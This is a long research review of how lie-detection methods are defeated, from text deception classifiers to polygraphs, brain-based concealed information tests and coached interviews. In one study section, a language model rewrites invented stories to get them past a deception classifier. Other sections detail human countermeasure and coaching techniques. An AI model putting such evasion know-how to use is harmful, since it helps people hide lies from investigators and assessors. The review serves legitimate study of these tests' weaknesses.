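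Many of the cues come from ideas about how remembering an event differs from making one up. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) draws on four of these ideas. People who remember an event may mention more sights, sounds, places and times, while people who invent one may use more words about thinking. Liars may say "I" less often because the lie makes them uncomfortable. They may use shorter words and simpler language because lying takes effort. They may also leave out names, dates and places that someone could check.

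Each cue is weak by itself. Loconte and colleagues estimate that checkable details alone would give an accuracy of about 60%, and one typical category of words about 55%. Models do better because they combine many cues. More advanced models have added little. Language models with extra training on examples of lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models, and large language models, which mostly worked from instructions alone, were 1.2 points less accurate.

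The 74.4% figure is probably too high for real use. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements that researchers could fully verify. A quarter used a set of hotel reviews in which the real ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Mechanical Turk. A model could learn to tell these two sources apart instead of detecting lies, much as the Myers-Briggs model relied on forum users naming their own types. Accuracy also fell by nearly five points on average when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one used to train it.

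The drop can be much larger. The classifier that Pfründer and colleagues used in their experiment correctly judged 78% of new stories from the same collection as its training data, but only 51% to 59% of hotel reviews, opinions, plans and court testimony. The attacks described below used the one kind of text that this classifier could judge reasonably well.

### Ten tries to change the verdict

The stories came from Hippocorpus, a collection of about 5,000 personal stories. Some writers described a memorable event from their own lives and summarised it in a few sentences. Others received only a summary and invented a story to fit it. The invented stories count as lies here, although their writers were following instructions and had nothing to hide. Pfründer and colleagues shortened the stories to about 500 characters and trained a language model called ModernBERT to tell the two kinds apart.

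They then chose 262 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each participant received one story with the classifier's verdict and confidence, and had to rewrite the story to change the verdict. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, sound natural and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, participants saw the new verdict and confidence. They stopped when the verdict changed or after ten attempts.

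The researchers recruited 330 people online. They also had Meta's language model Llama 3.3 carry out 330 attacks with the same instructions and feedback. Each of these attacks used one story from the same set of 262. The researchers excluded model rewrites that were too short and people who failed attention checks. Independent raters judged how well the rewrites matched the original summaries, and the researchers removed the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings. That left 223 attacks by people and 278 by the language model.

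| Attacker | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model | 90.6% | 4.2% | 0.77 |

To make a truth look like a lie, people tended to remove sensory and background detail from the stories and add words about thinking. To make a lie look true, they did the opposite, though the changes were smaller. One participant tried to sound callous by writing that a neighbour had "dropped dead" instead of "passed away". Another removed specifics, such as what people had eaten.

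Changing details seems to have worked best. Of the 49 people who mainly described changing details, 36 (73%) succeeded, compared with 34 of the 82 (41%) who described general rewording. People chose their own strategies, so more skilled participants may simply have been more likely to think of changing details.

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a fairly accurate sense of how lies read, even if they can't put it into words. That may be true, but participants saw their score after every attempt, so some could have learned how to change their wording by trial and error.

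The language model made much the same changes whatever its goal. It used longer words, more complex sentences and fewer words about thinking, all of which the theories associate with true accounts. These changes worked very well on lies but hardly ever on truths. Two other language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also lowered the classifier's confidence much more on lies than on truths. The researchers suggest that training language models to be honest may have left them without a good sense of deceptive wording, but they didn't test this explanation.

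The weakness hardly matters to someone hiding a lie, who only needs to make the lie look true. Making a truth look like a lie would mainly help discredit someone else's statement.

### Why the AUC is misleading here

People's rewrites lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.86 to 0.59, while the language model's lowered it only to 0.77. But the language model got more lies past the classifier, nine out of ten compared with about half for people.

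The AUC depends only on how truths rank against lies, not on the cutoff between "true" and "false". Suppose three truths score 95, 90 and 85 for truthfulness, and three rewritten lies score 75, 65 and 55. Every truth ranks above every lie, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But if the cutoff is 50, the classifier labels all three lies "true".

The classifier's accuracy was almost the same after the language model's rewrites (46%) as after people's (48%). It accepted 91% of the lies and 96% of the truths that the language model had rewritten, so a verdict of "true" was weak evidence that a statement was true, but the truths still tended to score higher than the lies. People's rewrites mixed up the ranking more, because they raised the scores of lies and lowered the scores of truths.

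An assessor could raise the cutoff to use what remains of the classifier's ranking. But this would label more true stories as lies, and the classifier had already mislabelled 27% of them before the attacks.

Comparing the results with 0.86 also understates how much the attackers reduced the classifier's performance. That figure covers all 505 test stories, including those the classifier got wrong, but the attackers received only stories it had labelled correctly and confidently. Every truthful story they received had a truthfulness score of at least 80, and every lie had a score of at most 20. On these stories, the AUC therefore started at 1 and accuracy at 100%.

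### Would any rewording have worked?

Some lies might have passed as true after any change of wording, because a very confident verdict is often partly due to chance, and a reworded story will tend to get a less extreme score. To measure this effect, Pfründer and colleagues had Llama reword the same stories once each, without telling it anything about lies or a classifier. They compared these versions with Llama's first attempts in the main experiment.

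Rewording the lies without trying to fool the classifier made 35.4% of them pass as truths, compared with 53.8% for the first deliberate attempt to fool it. About two-thirds of the first-attempt success would therefore have happened without trying to fool the classifier. Further attempts with feedback raised the total to 90.6%.

Luck in the original verdicts probably explains little of the 35.4%, because it should have affected the truths too, and plain rewording made fewer than 1% of the truths look like lies. The classifier had more likely learned to associate something about the language model's polished prose with true stories.

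So someone could fool the classifier without meaning to, just by asking a chatbot to tidy up an invented story. Pfründer and colleagues warn that translating or summarising a lie might have the same effect. Another classifier could tell the language model's deliberate rewrites from the originals almost perfectly, so the rewording does leave traces. But honest people use chatbots too, so these traces aren't evidence of a lie.

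The researchers didn't have anyone reword stories without trying to deceive, so we can't tell how much of people's 52.7% success rate came from rewording alone.

### Aiming at the right judge

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested attackers that had one attempt and no feedback. The study used full-length stories from the same collection and two classifiers. The simpler classifier, which counted words and short phrases, was right 64% of the time. The other, a language model with extra training on the stories, was right 78% of the time.

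The attacks used language models to rewrite the invented stories and left the true ones unchanged. In one study, GPT-4-turbo rewrote the lies to look true to human readers. The prompt either left the method open or asked for added details that nobody could check.

In another study, the newer GPT-4o aimed its rewrites either at human readers who judge stories by how detailed they are, or at the simple classifier. The instructions for targeting the classifier described the type of model and gave its estimate of the chance that the story was true. They also listed, in shortened form, the ten words and phrases that most affected the classifier's judgments. Most of these, such as "ago", "year", "recent" and "last", place an event in time. The list didn't show whether each one counted towards truth or lying.

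| How the lies were rewritten | Simple classifier's accuracy | Language-model classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 64% | 78% |
| For human readers, any approach | 64% | 71% |
| For human readers, adding uncheckable details | 65% | 77% |
| For human readers who judge by detail | 63% | Not tested |
| For the simple classifier | 51% | Not tested |

Only the rewrites aimed at the simple classifier reduced its accuracy to chance. It labelled 55% of the lies as lies, but also 54% of the truths as lies. Similarly, rewrites aimed at human readers reduced their accuracy to chance, while rewrites aimed at the classifier did not.

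Kleinberg and colleagues call this match between an attack and its judge "target alignment". It matters because a change to a story affects a score only if it alters something the judge uses. In one rewrite, GPT-4-turbo added a lake shimmering in the moonlight to a story about a log cabin. A human reader may find this detail convincing, but a classifier that counts a few hundred common words and phrases probably gives "moonlight" no weight. Adding or removing "a month ago" changes the story much less but could affect the score more.

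Similarly, the Kenyan phone users' changes in behaviour mostly went in the right direction only when they could see the formula. Pfründer and colleagues' results suggest that attackers may not need to see the formula if they can see their scores. The participants knew nothing about the classifier's inner workings, but they could use their scores to keep only the changes that helped.

Rewriting a lie can help it get past a classifier even when the rewrite isn't aimed at the classifier. When GPT-4-turbo chose its own way to rewrite lies for human readers, the share that the language-model classifier caught fell from 80% to 65%. This fits Pfründer and colleagues' finding that plain rewording gets some lies past a classifier. The rewritten lies were much shorter than the true stories, which may have made them easier to catch.

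The drop to 51% also came from the weaker of the two classifiers, which was only 14 points better than guessing to begin with. Kleinberg and colleagues chose it partly because they could see which words it relied on. They didn't aim any rewrites at the more accurate classifier, which has no comparable list of words to give an attacker. But Pfründer and colleagues used a classifier of this more complex kind, and attackers who got feedback often fooled it.

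### Real money, but no algorithm to beat

The people in Pfründer and colleagues' experiment knew about the classifier, but they were paid by the hour and were not defending a lie of their own. Other studies have looked at people who had a reason to lie well but didn't know that a classifier would analyze their words or behavior.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023), in *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, collected one true and one false statement about weekend plans from each of 768 people. Writers earned a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. A text classifier was right about 67% of the statements, while human readers were right about 46% of the time. The classifier caught 81% of the lies, but it also labelled 47% of the truths as lies.

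*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) studied deception with far higher stakes, among 430 contestants on *Golden Balls*, a British game show with an average final prize of over £13,000. In the last round, two contestants talk for about 20 seconds and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, that person takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Almost all contestants indicated that they would split, but 46% stole.

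The researchers trained an algorithm on 302 of the contestants and tested it on the other 128. It correctly predicted 65.6% of their choices, with an AUC of 0.71. People who watched the conversations were right 53.5% of the time, with an AUC of 0.53. With only 128 contestants in the test, the algorithm's accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The contestants had a strong reason to be convincing, and they faced an opponent trying to work out whether they were lying. But they couldn't have adjusted to the model, because the show ran from 2007 to 2009 and the researchers analysed the recordings years later.

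Both studies also trained their classifiers on people with the same motive as the people they tested. The training data therefore already included any usual efforts to seem honest, and the classifiers could learn whatever cues remained. Kecht and colleagues' cover-letter models had a harder task, because they were trained on people with no reason to fake and then used to score people who had one. So a classifier can still do better than chance when people have a strong motive, at least if it was trained on equally motivated people.

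The game-show result is weaker evidence about words than about lie detection in general, because the algorithm also used facial expressions, voice, age, gender and the size of the prize. Age and prize size were among its important predictors, and a contestant can't fake either during a conversation. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's main results don't show how accurate the algorithm would have been with words alone.

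Some of the verbal cues would be easy to fake. Contestants who made an explicit, unconditional promise to split were less likely to steal. The promise wasn't binding, so a contestant who knew the algorithm used this cue could make one. Perhaps the cue worked because some people dislike telling an outright lie. Earlier research on the show, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite, found that contestants whose statements left room for a more innocent interpretation were more likely to steal. Someone who doesn't mind lying outright would benefit most from learning about the cue.

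### Hiding your own lie or trait

An applicant with something to hide has some advantages over a person editing a stranger's story, because she doesn't have to preserve the original meaning and can build her lie around real events. Loconte and colleagues point out that people often embed lies in mostly true accounts, whereas 64% of the research reports examined outright fabrication. An applicant who worked on a project but falsely claims to have led it can describe the meetings, colleagues and deadlines from memory. A classifier that relies on vivid or checkable detail would have little basis for detecting her lie.

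A job applicant's main disadvantage compared with the participants in Pfründer and colleagues' experiment is that she usually can't see the classifier's confidence or submit ten versions. The participants who changed the verdict took 3.3 attempts on average, so a single attempt without feedback would presumably work less often. In a recorded interview, she would also have to choose her words as she spoke. An applicant who writes her answers at home and can query the same model the employer uses is much closer to the participants' position.

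The success rates are also hard to generalise because of which stories were used. All of them started far from the cutoff, so borderline lies should be easier to get past the classifier. But extreme scores tend to become less extreme after any change, which may have made the participants' task easier. The 52.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all lies that people could get past the classifier.

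None of these experiments tested a personality classifier. I expect target alignment to carry over best, because it follows from how any score works, not from anything specific to lying. An applicant who tries to sound generally impressive will raise her conscientiousness score only if her changes affect the cues the model uses. This could happen by accident. For example, Llama's rewrites used longer words, and longer words raised conscientiousness scores in Hickman and colleagues' models.

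The success rates are less likely to carry over to personality classifiers. A lie classifier gives one of two verdicts, and the attacker only has to change the verdict. An applicant may have to outscore other people who are also trying to look good, and may need high scores on several traits at once. A change that helps with one trait could hurt another, as when talking more about feelings might make her seem warmer but also more anxious.

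## How have people beaten polygraphs and brain-based lie tests?

Guilty people who learn a simple physical or mental technique can often beat a polygraph, while those who improvise usually can't. For decades, researchers have trained people to beat lie tests, so their studies are good evidence of how much difference training makes.

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. None of these reveals a lie by itself, because fear, surprise and effort affect them too. The examiner therefore compares a person's reactions to different questions, and anyone who can change their reactions to some of the questions can change the result. Anything a person does for this purpose is called a countermeasure.

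### Two kinds of comparison

In a comparison question test, the examiner asks relevant questions about the offence, such as "Did you take the ring?", and comparison questions about vaguer misdeeds, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" In theory, guilty people react more strongly to the relevant questions, while innocent people react more strongly to the comparison questions because few people can confidently deny every small theft.

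Suppose a thief's reactions average 8 points on the relevant questions and 5 on the comparison questions. The difference of +3 suggests guilt. If she can raise her reactions to the comparison questions to 10, the difference becomes -2 and she looks innocent, even though her reactions to the relevant questions haven't changed.

A concealed information test measures recognition instead. The examiner might name a ring, a watch, a bracelet, a brooch and a necklace, only one of which was stolen. The stolen item is called the probe, and the others are called irrelevant items. Someone who knows about the crime should react most strongly to the probe. An innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of doing so, and a 1 in 625 chance of doing so on four such questions in a row. A thief can beat this test by reacting more to the irrelevant items or less to the probe.

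Both tests work fairly well on people who haven't learned to beat them. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a body that advises the US government, analysed 52 sets of laboratory data covering 3,099 examinations. The median AUC was 0.86 overall, 0.88 for concealed information tests and 0.85 for comparison question tests. The difference between the two tests could be due to chance. The Council thought these figures probably overstated accuracy in real investigations.

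### What training adds

Physical countermeasures include causing oneself slight pain and tensing muscles. Mental ones include arithmetic and exciting or emotional thoughts. Most are meant to strengthen reactions to the comparison questions or irrelevant items. The Council found no published studies that had tested the common belief that countermeasures can't weaken reactions to the relevant questions.

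In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) recruited 120 people from the general community, of whom 20 were innocent of a mock crime and 100 were guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty people to use a physical or mental countermeasure during the comparison questions. About half of those 80 beat the test, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the two kinds of countermeasure worked about equally well.

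The concealed information test had the same weakness. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, Honts and other colleagues offered 40 people money for a truthful result. They explained the test to some of the guilty participants and trained them in a countermeasure. Pressing the toes to the floor reduced the test's accuracy more than counting backwards by sevens did. Because these participants received both an explanation and training, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

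Some measurements were harder to change than others. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) reviews two experiments in which mental countermeasures made it harder to detect concealed knowledge from sweating, but not from breathing. Perhaps the participants weren't trying to change their breathing. People can control their breath more easily than their sweat, so someone who knew that the test used breathing might be better at beating it.

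Examinees also have to use a countermeasure at the right moment. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (2019) describes an early experiment in which people who used countermeasures on the critical items became easier to detect, because they had strengthened the reaction that gave them away.

### Trying hard without knowing how

Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, studied 65 people from four mock-crime experiments, all of whom could win money by appearing truthful. Even without training, 60% of the guilty participants said they had used a countermeasure, usually relaxing or controlling their breathing. These efforts didn't help them beat the test. One likely reason is that relaxing can weaken reactions to every question without changing the differences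 between those reactions.

A lie test can be more accurate when the people taking it believe it works. Kircher, Packard and colleagues (2001) describe an experiment by Bradley and Janisse with 192 students, half of whom had committed a mock theft. Before the real test, each student did three demonstrations with cards and was told that the machine had caught them in none, one, two or all three. The more often students thought it had caught them, the better their skin reactions separated the guilty from the innocent. Their heart rate and pupils showed no such effect. The editorial *Deception research today* (2014) describes a brain-imaging study in which lies and truths differed more when participants believed that a lie detector was switched on.

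Wanting to beat the test doesn't seem to help people much either if they don't know how. In *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*, money made no difference to the brain response that the test relied on. The National Research Council cites Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's meta-analysis of 80 laboratory studies, which found that concealed information tests were *more* accurate when people had money at stake or were given instructions meant to motivate them. The Council found no clear link between incentives and accuracy in its own, stricter selection of studies.

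Innocent people also have reasons to use countermeasures, since they sometimes fail polygraphs. But the Council found evidence that some countermeasures make innocent people look more deceptive. Several agencies also told the Council that they might treat suspected countermeasure use as seriously as a failed test.

### Could a spy do it?

The National Research Council concluded that people can deliberately alter every reaction a polygraph measures, and that research justified concern that people could learn successful countermeasures. It worried most about spies, who have strong motives and may have an intelligence service to train them. It judged polygraphs too inaccurate to rely on for screening security staff, even if nobody used countermeasures. In one hypothetical example, a test with an AUC of 0.90 passes eight out of ten spies but still classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, because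 nearly all employees are innocent.

The Council was more cautious about how well countermeasures work in practice. Most of the evidence came from Honts and his colleagues. All the experiments used mock crimes, and most used researchers or their assistants as examiners. The studies rarely checked whether a countermeasure had changed the body's reactions in the intended way. The Council found no public research on highly motivated people with extensive training. It asked federal agencies for classified research, but a classified briefing for some of its members didn't reveal any.

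Whether examiners can spot countermeasures is also uncertain. An early experiment by Honts and colleagues suggested that examiners could, but they did poorly in later experiments, and the Council found no evidence that they could detect mental countermeasures.

Records from real investigations don't reliably show how often people beat the polygraph. The seven field datasets that the Council accepted had a median AUC of 0.89, but researchers often knew who was guilty only because someone had confessed. A guilty person who beats the test is less likely to face a hard interrogation and confess, so people who beat it tend to be missing from the data. Individual cases are weak evidence too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, but an imperfect test will pass some guilty people who don't try to beat it.

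Japan is the only country where investigators routinely use the concealed information test. According to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, Japanese examiners watch for suspicious movements and sighs and tell people to stop. They also measure several bodily reactions, including breathing, so a mental countermeasure that affects only sweating is less likely to change the result. These precautions make sense, but nobody knows how many people beat the test despite them.

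### Brain waves and the redesigned test

Many brain-based tests look for recognition, which feels automatic, by measuring the P300. This is a rise in electrical activity, picked up by electrodes on the scalp, that begins about a third of a second after a person notices something rare and meaningful. In a test about a theft, the stolen item should produce a larger P300 than the irrelevant items, but only in someone who recognises it.

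In 2004, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that people could beat this test by making small, hidden responses to irrelevant items, such as slightly moving a finger or toe. The responses made those items meaningful, so those items also produced a larger P300. A version of the test with six crime details detected 82% of guilty people who used no countermeasures, but only 18% of those who used them. In a version with one detail, the rate fell from 92% to 50%.

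Rosenfeld's group then redesigned the test as the Complex Trial Protocol. In the old version, people had to classify each item as soon as it appeared. In the new one, they first press the same "I saw it" button for every item, then make a separate decision about a second item a moment later. This leaves more attention for recognising the first item. People who add a secret response also tend to press the button late, which reveals the countermeasure. In the first experiment with this design, in 2008, the researchers detected over 90% of guilty people, whether or not they used countermeasures.

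Researchers then looked for ways to beat the new version. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020) describes how people learned through practice to make the secret response and press the button at the same time, which removed the delay, one of the test's two safeguards. The P300 still exposed more than 80% of them, so the new version was much harder to beat than the original.

People can also weaken the response to the probe itself. In *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013) found that people could hide guilty knowledge by deliberately not calling the crime to mind when they saw a reminder of it. This challenges the assumption that brain activity linked to remembering is automatic.

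Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, redesigned the test to show items so quickly that people barely noticed the irrelevant ones and had little time to respond to them secretly. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test*, told people during the test how well they were hiding their knowledge, and measured their brain responses to this feedback. Trained countermeasures made the P300 to the items less useful, but the P300 to the feedback still had an AUC of 0.86. However, the participants had trained to change their responses to the items, and someone who trained to control their response to the feedback might do better.

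### Hiding a memory from a trained decoder

In 2011, Ganis and colleagues tested countermeasures against a concealed information test that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. They taught people to link some of the irrelevant items to finger and toe movements too small to see. The test's accuracy in identifying individuals who were hiding something fell from 100% to 33%. The technique left traces in the part of the brain that controls movement, where an examiner could have looked for it.

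A purely mental technique leaves no such trace. Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*, gave 20 people a secret number between 3 and 8 to hide. In the countermeasure condition, participants focused on how the secret digit looked and recalled memories linked to the others. The AUC for telling people with a secret from people without one, based on average activity in seven brain regions, fell from 0.86 to 0.71, mostly because the response to the secret digit weakened. The response to the other digits barely rose.

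Hsu and colleagues also trained a classifier on activity across the whole brain, and countermeasures didn't significantly reduce its accuracy. But this classifier was fairly inaccurate even without countermeasures, and a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate drop.

*Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns* (Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment most like an attack on a personality classifier. Twenty-four men memorised 200 faces. The next day, they saw those faces mixed with 200 new ones while in a brain scanner. For the first half, they truthfully said whether they had seen each face before. The researchers used the scans from this half to train a separate decoder for each man. A decoder is a classifier that learns which patterns of brain activity go with recognising a face.

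In the second half, the men tried to fool the computer. When they recognised a face, they pressed "new" and concentrated on the lighting and other features of the photograph. When they didn't, they pressed "old" and thought of someone they knew who looked similar. The researchers then tested how well different decoders could tell recognised faces from new ones.

| Decoder trained on | Tested on | AUC |
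|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | Truthful answers | 0.67 |
| Truthful answers | Concealment | 0.51 |
| Concealment | Concealment | 0.78 |
| Concealment | Truthful answers | 0.52 |

The decoder trained on truthful answers did no better than guessing when the men tried to hide their memories. Even among the 10% of its decisions with the highest confidence, only 52% were correct, compared with 73% when the men were truthful.

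Uncapher and colleagues offer good evidence that the change of task was not the only reason the decoder failed. They trained a decoder on the scans taken four to six seconds after each face appeared in the truthful half, then applied it to scans taken about four seconds later in the concealment half. Its AUC was 0.43, significantly below chance. A change of task could easily add noise and bring the AUC down to 0.5. In earlier work by the same laboratory, decoding fell to near chance when people simply rated how attractive the faces were, with no reason to hide anything. But an AUC below 0.5 suggests that faked recognition looked somewhat like real recognition.

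The decoder could still detect a faint trace of memory (AUC 0.55) four to six seconds after a face appeared, probably because the men had to recognise the face before they knew which technique to use. This trace was clearer in men who remembered the faces better, so a witness to a violent crime might find it harder to hide what they know than a student who has memorised 200 strangers' faces.

The AUC of 0.78 shows that a decoder can work well on people who are trying to fool it, if it was trained on such people. But every man used the same two techniques, and the decoder could simply learn to tell those techniques apart. The researchers also knew which faces each man really recognised. An investigator doesn't know this about a suspect, and a suspect might use another technique.

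### Faking a reaction-time test

The autobiographical Implicit Association Test needs only a computer, on which people use two keys to sort sentences as quickly as possible. Some sentences are plainly true or false, such as "I am in front of a computer", and others describe two possible events, such as stealing a CD or reading an article. People should be faster when the event that really happened shares a key with the true sentences. The first study reported 91% accuracy in identifying the true event, and the test's supporters suggested it might be resistant to faking.

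In *Cheating the Lie Detector*, Verschuere, Prati and De Houwer (2009) ran three experiments on whether guilty people can beat a lie test. In the first, people guilty of a mock theft got an innocent result. In the other two, guilty people could fake the test even if they had never taken it before, and even with a time limit for each response. They were told to slow down in the part of the test that would otherwise have been easy for them, which is simpler than speeding up in the hard part.

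Very slow answers are easy to notice, and other researchers later built an algorithm that caught many successful fakers from their response patterns. But *Deception research today* describes a different reaction-time test in which participants who were briefly trained and told to lie faster took no longer to lie than to tell the truth.

### What carries over to personality classifiers

A lie test compares one person's reactions to different items within a single session, while a personality score compares one person's usual behaviour with other people's. The most effective way to beat a polygraph, reacting more to the comparison questions, therefore has no direct equivalent in an automated interview. An applicant can't look more extraverted by changing her response to a neutral question, because the model doesn't use one as a baseline. The closest equivalent among personality tests is a fully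 ipsative questionnaire, where a higher score on one trait means a lower score on others.

A person taking a lie test has to control reactions that last a few seconds. Someone trying to fool a classifier that reads years of social media posts would have to change far more behaviour, although controlling their behaviour for a ten-minute interview would be a much smaller task.

The gap between knowing about a test and knowing how to beat it should also exist for personality classifiers, because it doesn't depend on what the test measures. The guilty people in the polygraph experiments knew they were taking a lie test, and many could win money by passing. Improvising didn't help them, but a short training session did. The Kenyan phone users were in much the same position as the untrained people when the formula was secret.

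Training may help less against a personality classifier, though. The rule behind a polygraph test can be explained in a sentence and is the same for everyone. Most personality classifiers have no such rule unless one easy cue dominates, as word count may have done in Stevenor and colleagues' models.

Feedback can partly replace an explanation. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (2023) describes a test that uses eye movements to detect whether people recognise a face. Individual feedback effectively trained people to thwart the test, although a classifier that analysed their eye movements could still detect familiar faces. Feedback may have similarly helped the people who rewrote stories in Pfründer and colleagues' experiment.

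A personality classifier trained on volunteers with nothing at stake is like Uncapher and colleagues' decoder trained on truthful answers, and it could fail in the same way when applicants start faking. Training it on real applicants might help, but only if developers have a measure of those traits that the applicants haven't faked, and if future applicants fake in similar ways.

The P300 test and the autobiographical test both looked hard to beat until researchers taught people how. A vendor who shows that uncoached applicants can't raise their scores has tested only improvised faking. A better experiment would randomly assign applicants to four groups: one that doesn't know about the classifier, one that knows about it, one that can also win a reward for a high score, and one that also learns which cues count. Comparing each group's scores with a measure of personality taken when nothing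 was at stake would show how much awareness, reward and coaching each reduce the classifier's accuracy.

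## Does coaching defeat interview methods for judging credibility?

A few minutes of coaching can raise a liar's score to an honest person's level on the best-known method for judging whether an account is true. A newer method seems to work better when interviewees know how it works, although the results are mixed. Both methods rely on trained people instead of software, but an assessor who adds up points for a fixed list of features works much like a classifier that adds up cues.

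### Scoring an account for signs of memory

Psychologists developed criteria-based content analysis to assess children's testimony about sexual abuse, where there is often no other evidence. An assessor reads a statement and looks for 19 features that true accounts tend to have. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verbal Lie Detection* that the first 13, such as plentiful detail, events told out of order and unexpected complications, are supposedly hard for liars to invent. Liars supposedly avoid the other six, such as correcting themselves and admitting that they have forgotten something, because they think these sound suspicious. Criminal courts in Canada and several Western European countries accept verdicts based partly on this analysis.

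Reality monitoring uses a shorter list of cues, which many lie classifiers also use. Assessors treat mentions of sights, sounds, places and times as signs that an account is true, and they treat reasoning, such as "it was cold, so I must have worn a coat", as a sign of invention.

Both methods separate true accounts from false ones moderately well. In meta-analyses of adults' statements, truth-tellers scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than liars on both, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65. Criteria-based analysis did better on children's statements, with a gap of 0.78 standard deviations, or an AUC of about 0.71.

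### Teaching liars the criteria

Vrij, Kneller and Mann (2000), in *Effect of Informing Liars About Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, randomly assigned 45 people to three groups. One group watched a video and described it. The other two had only an outline and had to talk as if they had seen the video, and one of these groups first learned about the criteria used in the analysis. The coached liars scored about as high as the truth-tellers and significantly higher than the uncoached liars. A British expert in the method judged most of the coached liars truthful. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between coached liars and truth-tellers.

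*Will the truth come out?* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2002) used a live event instead of a video and tested children as well as undergraduates. Participants told the truth or lied about who had wiped a blackboard, some as witnesses and others as suspects. Coaching again raised liars' scores.

Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues describe the coaching in detail in a follow-up with 180 people, *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*. Truth-tellers played Connect 4 with an experimenter until someone walked in and wiped some formulas off a board. The liars played no game and met no visitor. The experimenter told them she had wiped the board herself and asked them to pretend that both had happened. Participants who convinced an interviewer earned a small reward, £5 for undergraduates.

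About half the participants received light coaching, in which they were told that the interviewer was more likely to believe a detailed account. The rest also received heavy coaching, with up to eight tips based on the criteria. Liars learned to make up conversation, invent a small mishap such as dropping some game pieces, correct themselves, and admit to forgetting minor things. They then rehearsed with the experimenter, who prompted them for anything they had left out. Truth-tellers got similar tips about describing what had really happened. The training took less than ten minutes.

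| | Truth-tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria-based analysis (0 to 15), light coaching | 6.50 | 5.80 |
| Criteria-based analysis (0 to 15), heavy coaching | about 7.0 | about 6.6 |
| Reality monitoring (0 to 5), light coaching | 3.95 | 2.65 |
| Reality monitoring (0 to 5), heavy coaching | 3.60 | 2.95 |

The two approximate figures follow from the other averages in the study, if light and heavy coaching were equally common among truth-tellers and liars.

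Heavily coached liars scored about as high on criteria-based analysis as lightly coached truth-tellers, so an assessor could not easily use the scores to tell a well-prepared liar from an unprepared honest witness. When both groups were heavily coached, truth-tellers scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It also wasn't significantly smaller than the difference under light coaching, so the experiment doesn't establish that coaching everyone narrows the gap.

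Coaching made no difference to children aged six to eight, who learned only three of the criteria. This is reassuring for a method designed for child witnesses, but Vrij and colleagues note that longer training might have worked.

The gap on reality monitoring halved but remained significant, so coaching in one scoring system seems to carry over only partly to another. Nobody taught the participants the reality monitoring criteria, so the result doesn't show that the method still works on people who know them. Some of the tips probably even lowered their scores. A remark like "I think she was a bit annoyed" follows the advice to describe reactions, but in reality monitoring it may count as reasoning, and so as a sign of lying.

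Criteria-based scores also depended on social skill. Socially anxious people scored lower, while people who were good at managing impressions scored higher, mainly when they were lying.

### Warning people about checks

A liar has a reason to give plenty of detail, because people find detailed accounts convincing, but an investigator might check any detail and find it false. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* calls this the liars' dilemma. A liar can escape it by giving details that nobody can check, such as what the sky looked like on a walk alone. The verifiability approach therefore counts only details that someone could check, such as a conversation with a named person, a card payment or a walk past a security camera.

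In the "information protocol", interviewers tell people in advance that they will look for checkable details and may check them. In *The verifiability approach* (2014), Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested whether this warning would help liars beat the method. They collected written statements from 44 people who had stolen an exam on a university campus in a mock crime and 43 who had gone about their normal business there. Everyone claimed to be innocent, and half had received the warning.

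The warning led truth-tellers, but not liars, to include more checkable details. Among those warned, truth-tellers averaged 17.9 checkable details and liars 7.0, a gap of 1.14 standard deviations.

*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) repeated the part of the experiment with the warning, using 72 people in Amsterdam. Truth-tellers again gave more checkable details, averaging 7.2 to liars' 3.8, but the gap was only 0.50 standard deviations. One possible reason is that participants had 15 minutes on campus instead of 30, which gave truth-tellers less to report. Only 46% of participants thought it likely that anyone would check what they wrote. Since everyone received the warning, the replication can't show whether the warning helped.

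Simply counting all details, checkable or not, worked better in both experiments, giving a gap of 0.80 standard deviations in the replication and 1.56 in the original. So it isn't clear that sorting details by whether they can be checked is worth the trouble.

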